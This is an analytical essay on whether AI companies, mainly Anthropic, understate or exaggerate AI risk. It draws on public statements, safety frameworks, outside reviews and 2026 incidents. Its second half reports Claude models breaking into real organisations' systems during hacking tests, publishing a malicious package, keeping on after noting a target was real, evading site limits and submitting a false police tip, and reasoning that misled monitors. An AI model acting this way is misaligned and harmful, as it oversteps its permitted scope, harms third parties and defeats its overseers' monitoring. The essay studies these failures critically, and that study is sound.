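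One of the organisers' charges is that Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, came to much the same conclusion. He says the core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. The combination is unattractive, but the warnings and the statements to investors are both public, so the charge is easy to check.

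The closest thing to an answer came twelve days later, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI" and calls it a "race to the top", in which a responsible company pressures others to adopt good practices by showing that they are possible. For example, he says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies usually then take more interest in that practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

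### The charge that companies exaggerate

Many critics think that AI companies exaggerate the danger. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify. In his view, they were spreading fear of extinction to get laws that would cripple it. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch published Kayser-Bril's related argument about distracting politicians. Other critics see the warnings as advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to end the world.

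Ng's theory predicts that the companies will support rules that hurt small competitors. The evidence from California mostly goes against it. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they would be unlikely to do if they had been frightening legislators to get regulation. Anthropic did endorse a later law, SB 53 (the transparency act), but both measures exempted developers below a certain size, according to a reply made on the company's behalf and archived by The Code. The burden of SB 53 falls mainly on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

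Amodei's national proposals fit the theory better. POP RDI; RET;'s anonymous blog post *dario, please!* (2026) accuses him of using fear to get open models regulated, win companies an exemption from competition law and handicap Chinese developers. Export controls do hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. That doesn't make them a bad idea, but Anthropic's support for them is weak evidence of its sincerity, because a cynical company would support them too.

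Economists would look for costly signals, which are actions that support a claim because they would be expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Suppose that delaying a model would cost a developer $500 million in sales and bring it publicity worth $100 million. A developer that thinks the model is harmless won't delay, because it would lose $400 million. Another developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model will cause $100 billion of damage, and wants to prevent that damage. It would give up the $400 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 billion. Outsiders who see a delay can therefore infer that the developer believes its own warning. If the publicity were worth $600 million, both developers would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell which one believed the warning.

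A costly delay is therefore evidence against exaggeration. It is much weaker evidence against understatement, because a company that takes a danger seriously enough to delay might still describe it too mildly. The clearest sign of understatement would be a company taking more care in private than its public statements justify, for example by banning its own staff from using a model it advertised as harmless.

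The absence of costly action is harder to interpret. A company that warns of disaster and carries on as usual may not believe the warning, or may believe it and think that stopping would achieve nothing unless others stopped too. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, remarks that Amodei was very concerned about AI but not concerned enough to delay selling shares in Anthropic. The criticism is fair, but delaying the sale would not in itself have made any model safer.

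### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

The fullest public argument about whether Anthropic's principles cost it money took place on X in October 2026 (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was unimpressed by Anthropic's defence of its draft bill and asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. Amodei answered on 21 October by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer.

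Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists Calvin's nine items. Four were about speed: a team to design its own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to accelerate AI research. Two were about rules: Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, and it had written a separate "frontier compliance framework" that Calvin considered weaker than its main policy, with nothing binding about models used only inside the company. The other three were the draft bill, a letter to Congress about hacking incidents that Anthropic later walked back, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

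Amodei's list began with his company's support for SB 53. It also included strict biology filters, the delayed release of the Mythos-class models, his June essay on regulation, a clash with the Pentagon, and support for export controls. He also listed a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, detailed safety reports, and a plan to give 5% of the company's shares to a public benefit fund.

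The table gives a rough assessment of the main items.

| Action | Cost to Anthropic | Who else gained | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Raised by Calvin** | | | |
| Computing deals | Fixed bills for many years | Cloud companies and chipmakers | Racing |
| Using Claude to speed up AI research | Computing power it could have sold | Customers, if the models improve | Racing |
| Dropping the promise to pause alone | Some of its reputation | Rivals, who face less pressure to promise the same | Racing, and how far to trust earlier promises |
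| Separate compliance framework | Little | No obvious outsider | Understatement, if readers assume the stricter policy is the binding one |
| Letter to Congress | Embarrassment | No obvious outsider | Understatement |
| Draft bill | Goodwill among safety advocates | Other large developers | Mainly how much regulation it will accept |
| **Raised by Amodei** | | | |
| Support for SB 53 | Paperwork, legal exposure and political friction | The public | Understatement, since the act penalises misleading safety claims |
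| Biology filters | Frustrated researchers and lost sales | The public, and rivals with looser filters | Exaggeration |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | Four months of general sales and part of its lead | Companies that used the time to improve their security, and rivals | Exaggeration |
| Clash with the Pentagon | Government business | OpenAI, which made its own deal | Neither charge, since the dispute was about military use and surveillance |
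| 5% of shares | About $88 billion at the first day's closing price | Whoever the fund supports | Neither charge |

Most of Calvin's items are evidence that Anthropic is racing, which the company hardly denies. Amodei described the first four items as ordinary business decisions that came before his September appeal for a slowdown. That is true, but the acceleration continued after September. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts the company's chip contracts at about $800 billion, well above Calvin's figure. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent less than a third of its $8.9 billion computing bill on serving customers. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before (ABC News, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

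Amodei defended both changes to the rules as necessary for flexibility, and admitted that Anthropic could have handled the last three items better. His response does not adequately address the compliance framework. SB 53 forbids developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their published frameworks. A company that files a lenient framework to comply with the law and advertises a stricter policy elsewhere could lead the public to think the law binds it to the stricter one.

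The Mythos delay is the strongest item on Amodei's own list. Anthropic had the models in February 2026 but did not make any of them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime it gave access only to a few partners, who were strengthening defences against such attacks. Amodei wrote that the company "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the four-month delay took up a large part of the time in which Anthropic had almost no competition.

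凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, points out that Amodei gave no figure for the revenue he lost or the harm he prevented. Withholding a model because it is too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices on Amodei's list were expensive, but believes that other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to make several of them. He doesn't say whether the Mythos decision was one of these. Even so, a company only pretending to worry could have got most of the publicity by delaying for a few weeks.

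The biology filters may be a better signal because they bring little prestige. They often block legitimate research, and Amodei says that competitors use this to win customers. The anonymous blogger suspects that Anthropic wants biological discoveries for itself, since it restricts outsiders while hiring biologists for its own laboratories. But the filters also annoy paying customers every day, so they are unlikely to be a marketing tactic. In the company's own tests, an August update cut biology-related refusals, in which the system hands a question to a weaker model, by about 85%. It's not clear how much of that came from more accurate filters and how much from looser ones. If accuracy explains most of it, the earlier filters had been blocking much harmless work, and Anthropic had put up with the complaints for at least two months.

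The support for SB 53 matters more to the charge of understatement than either. A company that planned to mislead people about catastrophic risk would not want a law against doing so. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the act excuses sincere and reasonable mistakes and its penalties are small for a company of this size. Calvin's best evidence on the other side is the letter to Congress, the only item on his list that directly concerns whether Anthropic described its own models accurately.

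According to 凤凰网, Calvin also wrote that if OpenAI had done the same nine things, Anthropic's staff would have treated it as proof that their rival put profit before human lives. Zarkesh said something similar about his former colleagues a month later. Such a double standard would make people too trusting of their own company's safeguards, even if it didn't lower their estimate of the danger from AI.

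### The six-week training delay

On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied by then. He said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to safety projects.

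*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had paused some model launches. It also reports that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo runs, disagreed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports their median estimates of the effects:

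| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60–90-day waiting period, which Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months later |

In the first estimate, the net delay is only about a twentieth of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly. His group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it has some reason to find Anthropic's offer inadequate, but it publishes its model and anyone can change the assumptions. The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,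 criticized the 14 days more harshly. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, but he now thought 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

The delay could have been expensive for Anthropic even if it had little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The company must pay for its computing whether or not it is pretraining a model, although it can use the chips for other work. But investors seemed untroubled. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), adding roughly $260 billion to the company's value. The rise may have had nothing to do with the delay, but shareholders probably wouldn't have pushed the price up so far if they had expected the delay to do serious damage.

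Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic changed its plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asks whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks refining them anyway. Another replies that an insider would probably expose a sham. The METR evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check if they can see the original schedule.

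### Running a risk one has described accurately

Anthropic's critics often argue that it would stop if it really believed its warnings. The company answers, as quoted by Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without giving society the time it needs to deliberate. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If Amodei thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if another company does, then stopping alone looks like a bad bet, even though a 20% chance of disaster is appalling.

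The argument depends on how likely a rival is to build the technology if Anthropic withdraws. If a rival is certain to build it, Anthropic's withdrawal raises the risk from 20% to 40%. If the chance is one in two, the risk is 20% either way (half of 40%), and if the chance is lower, Anthropic should stop. The argument also depends on how careless the rivals are. If they would be as careful as Anthropic, its withdrawal could not raise the risk.

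A company can accurately state a 20% risk and still take it. If self-interest has distorted its reasoning, the error may be in how it judges its competitors, which is where Zarkesh thought his own judgment had gone wrong. The company's warnings about AI would not reveal that error.

The strategy also depends on the belief that somebody can build the technology safely. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this, and that "with the right choices" people can make the risks "very small". Lifland doubts this because he thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it. The claim is also in tension with Hubinger's admission, less than three months earlier, that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Amodei may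 be right that a plan is within reach. But Anthropic would have to stop building if it gave up his claim about how well people can control the danger, so motivated reasoning is more likely to affect that claim than any of the company's warnings.

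## Company safety findings compared with later and outside findings

Nobody can yet check Amodei's belief that people can make the risks of advanced AI very small, but claims about existing models are easier to check against later findings. If companies understate risk, their first accounts should usually turn out too mild. In 2026 Anthropic published three explanations of the same break-ins within six weeks, which makes this an unusually good test case.

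### The account of 30 July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own test records for anything similar, and by 24 July it had found three cases where its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic first described the cases publicly on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

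All three incidents happened during capture-the-flag exercises, which test hacking ability by asking a model to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, an outside company, provided the exercises. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic found six test runs, out of 141,006, in which Claude had broken into a real system.

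Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7. The model's fictional target shared a name with a real company's website, so the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 worked out that it could reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, so it tried to get a phone number, and then the money to pay for one, before finding a free email service that PyPI hadn't blocked. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Mythos 5 then used that company's credentials to get further into its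 systems. Early in the run, it had written that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as 2026.

In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

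Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). The models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

Anthropic published the most damaging facts, including the "NOT okay" remark, and conceded that Mythos 5's persistence fell short of how it should behave. But its interpretation of those facts was mild and relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

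Twenty-two members of the House of Representatives challenged the interpretation within two weeks. In a letter that the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) released on 10 August, they pointed out that Anthropic's own researchers had found that a model's written reasoning often omits what drives its behaviour. They asked whether the company had tested the models' stated belief in other ways, such as rerunning them with different evidence. If Anthropic knew that written reasoning was unreliable, it had grounds in July to be less confident. Its interpretation was therefore a modest understatement, which outsiders could dispute using facts Anthropic had given them.

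### What Anthropic had changed by September

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) expanded the explanation on 31 August, attributing the incidents to a failure of operational security and to "two alignment issues". One was motivated reasoning by the models, which may have interpreted signs that they were on the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

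Anthropic suspected that flaws in training had contributed. During a month-long freeze that began in April, it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for problems such as rewarding cheating. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use. Motivated reasoning could produce such errors, but so could overwork, since environments were arriving faster than staff could check them. To distinguish between these explanations, an outsider would need to know whether reviewers dismissed warnings more readily when fixing the problem would have delayed a model.

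Anthropic's researchers had run the kind of test the House members asked about by 9 September, when the company published a much longer assessment. They restarted the models partway through the original runs and changed the evidence the models saw. Clearer evidence that it was on the real internet made Mythos 5 more willing to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same outputs out of context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic now regretted making "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

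Monitoring software could make the same mistake. Anthropic tried some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. They showed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. The 31 August post had mentioned only three incidents from Anthropic's own tests, perhaps because the company hadn't finished scanning the overlooked transcripts or wanted to tell the victims first.

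The table compares the two accounts.

| 30 July | 9 September | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Three incidents in six runs, the earliest in April | Four incidents in seven runs, the earliest in January | Worse |
| Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | Two forms of misalignment as well | Worse |
| The models believed the systems were simulated | Their reasoning was biased toward that belief | Worse |
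| The newest model stopped when it saw the target was real | This may have been luck, as it carried on in most reruns | Worse |
| Newer models may behave better | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did serious harm in about 30% of simulated runs, Mythos 5 in about 80% | Roughly upheld |
| Safeguards on public models would have blocked the attacks | Fable 5's cyber filters would have blocked the three main ones | Upheld |
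| No model pursued a goal of its own | Still no sign of one | Upheld |

All four mistakes minimised the danger, but they are weaker evidence of bias than four independent mistakes would be. If honest mistakes were equally likely to exaggerate or minimise a danger, four independent ones would all minimise it one time in 16. These four come from one investigation, and the second and third rows are nearly the same mistake. The first row could hardly have changed in the other direction, because a search can easily miss a break-in but is unlikely to turn up one that never happened. This asymmetry weakens any attempt to detect bias by counting corrections.

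Anthropic's interpretation of the transcripts is better evidence of understatement, since the company could have misread them in either direction. It blamed the test set-up rather than the model, which was the reading that suited it. A company can fix a faulty test in a few weeks, but a misaligned model casts doubt on what it sells.

### What Anthropic told Congress

Anthropic answered the House members on 24 August. In a 2 September letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs and failed to answer most of the questions fully. Anthropic hadn't said how often in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its permitted environment. It also hadn't confirmed that the three incidents were the only ones, which was right given what it published a week later.

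Casar was also troubled that the earliest known incident had gone unnoticed for about three months, and saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught it. The January incident turned out to have gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic's worst statement about the incidents was also in a letter to Congress. Anthropic blamed the faulty test set-up and said the incidents should not be taken as "evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz quotes this sentence from Calvin's list of complaints. Anthropic later walked the statement back.

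A legislator would naturally take the sentence to mean that nothing was wrong with the models, but Anthropic's own researchers thought something was. The sentence is defensible if read very literally, because even in September Anthropic found no sign that a model had any goal except completing its exercise. But a model that breaks into strangers' computers to finish a test is dangerous even if it has no other goal.

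How bad this was depends partly on when the sentence was written. If it comes from the reply of 24 August, it came a week before the first public admission of alignment problems, and whoever drafted it may not have known what the investigators were finding. Casar criticized that reply in detail without mentioning the sentence. If Anthropic wrote it in September or later, the company told legislators something milder than it had already published, and incomplete information would not excuse that.

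Either way, legislators got a milder explanation than the public had by September. This fits the prediction that companies understate risk most to people who could restrict them, but the evidence is a single letter, which Anthropic's critics chose because it was embarrassing.

### Haste and candour

Anthropic attributes the mistakes to haste. It published six days after identifying the first three incidents, and says its wish to disclose quickly limited both its search and its analysis. Publishing quickly had benefits, since other companies could start checking their own tests and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach one of the three victims.

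Haste explains the missing transcripts well, but it explains the interpretation less well. Anthropic could have published the same facts just as quickly and said that it didn't yet know why the models had carried on. People in a hurry do tend to choose the explanation they find most natural, and for staff who have spent months making a model safe, that may well be a fault in someone's network settings. If so, the interpretation is an ordinary case of motivated reasoning.

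Anthropic's candour is still considerable evidence in its favour. The two victims it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins, so it could probably have kept quiet about them. It also made most of the later corrections itself, although it began the original search because of OpenAI's disclosure and found the gap in that search while preparing for METR's review.

Anthropic was similarly frank in its August risk report, where it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that for eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons had not been running on contractors' conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats this as the more serious disclosure. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic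 Risk Report*, credits the company with revealing alarming things it didn't have to disclose, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Outsiders can't easily check that presumption, which is the central difficulty in Dye's disclosure model.

Some failures in this episode came from missing evidence rather than understatement, which means presenting a risk as smaller than the company's evidence supports. Anthropic had reported milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier system cards, but its tests before release gave no warning that a model would go as far as Mythos 5 did. Readers of the cards would have been too reassured, as the company itself was.

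### The October disclosures and OpenAI's incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described further cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and had submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. It had also got around barriers to data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified the agencies and described the real-world impact as minimal.

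*Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) described the same disclosures more bluntly. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders had little chance to judge the impact. One case became public anyway. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, which is consistent with Anthropic's description. The police called it "unacceptable" that the company took two months to detect and report the incident.

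*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped giving models live web access during internal evaluations. That is a big precaution for incidents with minimal impact, and a company that acts more worried than it sounds may be understating a risk. But Anthropic announced the precaution, and it makes sense to stop a dangerous habit before it does damage.

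OpenAI's record is worse than Anthropic's in some ways and better in others. Its models escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's used a connection somebody had left open. OpenAI also had an earlier warning. In its full technical report, published on 26 August, it acknowledged that an internal team had noticed the models communicating without authorisation in late May and that nobody had escalated the finding. According to The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026), the House members who questioned OpenAI cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests.

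Once the attack was public, however, OpenAI produced a thorough account slightly faster than Anthropic. Its technical report came 36 days after its first disclosure, while Anthropic's long assessment took 41. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, OpenAI had also published an independent METR review by the start of September, when Anthropic was still planning one. OpenAI quarantined the model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

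Rep. Greg Casar calls OpenAI's reply insufficient too, and says he is "deeply concerned about the limited scope" of the investigation (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). In October METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents.

Most of what emerged about OpenAI after July, including the missed warning in May and the two employees' emails, made the company look worse. Later findings about Anthropic also made it look worse. But the investigators were mainly legislators, prosecutors and reporters, who have little reason to look for cases where a company described its failures too harshly.

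### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A better test is to have an outsider review the company's confidential evidence and judge whether the company's conclusion is right. METR has done this several times with Anthropic.

The first review covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which found a very low but not negligible risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would act on its own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR (2025) received the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, and interviewed key employees.

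In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It also said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without major incidents.

The May review was more critical. It dealt with a different danger, that a model might make a catastrophe possible by automating research and development in some field. METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report "inadequate to establish this". METR relied partly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

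By a strict standard, the May review showed that Anthropic had understated risk, since the company presented a danger as smaller than its published argument could support. But METR thought the conclusion itself was right. An experienced reviewer with unredacted text and access to staff would have had a good chance of noticing if Anthropic had been concealing a large danger in these models, and would hardly have endorsed the words "very low". These reviews are the best evidence that Anthropic did not greatly understate the risk from its models in early 2026.

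Some of the agreement exists because METR had already influenced the reports. For the March review, it saw one version dated 11 February and another dated 3 March, and METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the second. Readers who compare the final report with METR's verdict may therefore see less disagreement than there was at first. Anthropic also corrects some reports on its own. It published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) about Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, and within three days added a changelog that narrowed some of the original claims.

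A more worrying limitation is that METR could only review what Anthropic knew, so if Anthropic's records were incomplete, the two could agree and both be too confident. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real systems during a test. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew this in March, when METR took comfort from the model's clean public record. The model was running without its usual safeguards, so the incident doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use, but a reviewer would surely have wanted to know about it.

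The August report's change from "very low" to "low" has the same weakness, because the report covered the period to 15 July, eight days before Anthropic started the search that found the break-ins.

### Grades for safety frameworks

METR has looked most closely at one company. Other groups compare many companies at once but rely mainly on what the companies publish.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, graded eight companies on 35 indicators in the winter 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The indicators covered risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while the other five, including Meta and xAI, were in the D range. No company got higher than a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI at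 least as capable as people.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Even a company that combined the best practices in all 12 frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not, for instance, set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept.

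If a company promises to keep risk "acceptable" without defining the word, nobody can show later that it broke the promise, and readers may assume a stricter standard than the company has in mind.

Developers may also be disclosing less. Their average score on the *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which a Stanford-led team compiles from 100 indicators, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the team changed many of the indicators in between.

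None of these scores measures whether a company's statements are true. A developer could score well for a detailed framework and still describe its test results too favourably, while one that publishes almost nothing could be accurate in what it does publish. The graders also choose which practices to count, and a campaigning group may choose demanding ones. The scores are useful mainly for showing where understatement would be hard to detect. On that basis, Meta and xAI deserve more suspicion than Anthropic because they have published far less that people can check, even though most of the examples in this section come from Anthropic.

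### How independent the outsiders are

METR works inside AI companies by invitation. Anthropic agreed to let it investigate the four break-ins with wide access to transcripts and employees. The transcripts include some from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides had to agree to any extension. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, but because Anthropic could decline an extension, METR had some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

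In October 2026 Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

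The comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look more independent than it is. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, whereas either company could presumably end or shrink its programme. The experiments on auditors and hired agents suggest that working alongside employees every day may also influence what evaluators think. Evaluators also depend on staff who are willing to talk to them, so the dispute over whether OpenAI fired Korbak for how he dealt with METR matters beyond his own case.

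Redaction is less of a problem when the evaluator can say whether it mattered. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had not removed anything important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to rely on METR's word, but not on the companies', about what was redacted.

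Outsiders who are more independent of a company usually see less of its evidence. Casar and his colleagues had no obligations to Anthropic and asked some of the best questions of the summer, but they didn't get the logs that Anthropic agreed to show METR. The UK government's AI Security Institute has better access because it tests models itself. On 4 August it reported that Mythos 5, which its testers had given internet access, had used fake identities and tried to slip malicious code into a software project on GitHub. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) says the institute found no resulting harm in the real world. Five days earlier, Anthropic had blamed its own incidents mainly on a connection that should have been closed, but in the institute's test Mythos 5 attacked outsiders through a connection that was meant to be open.
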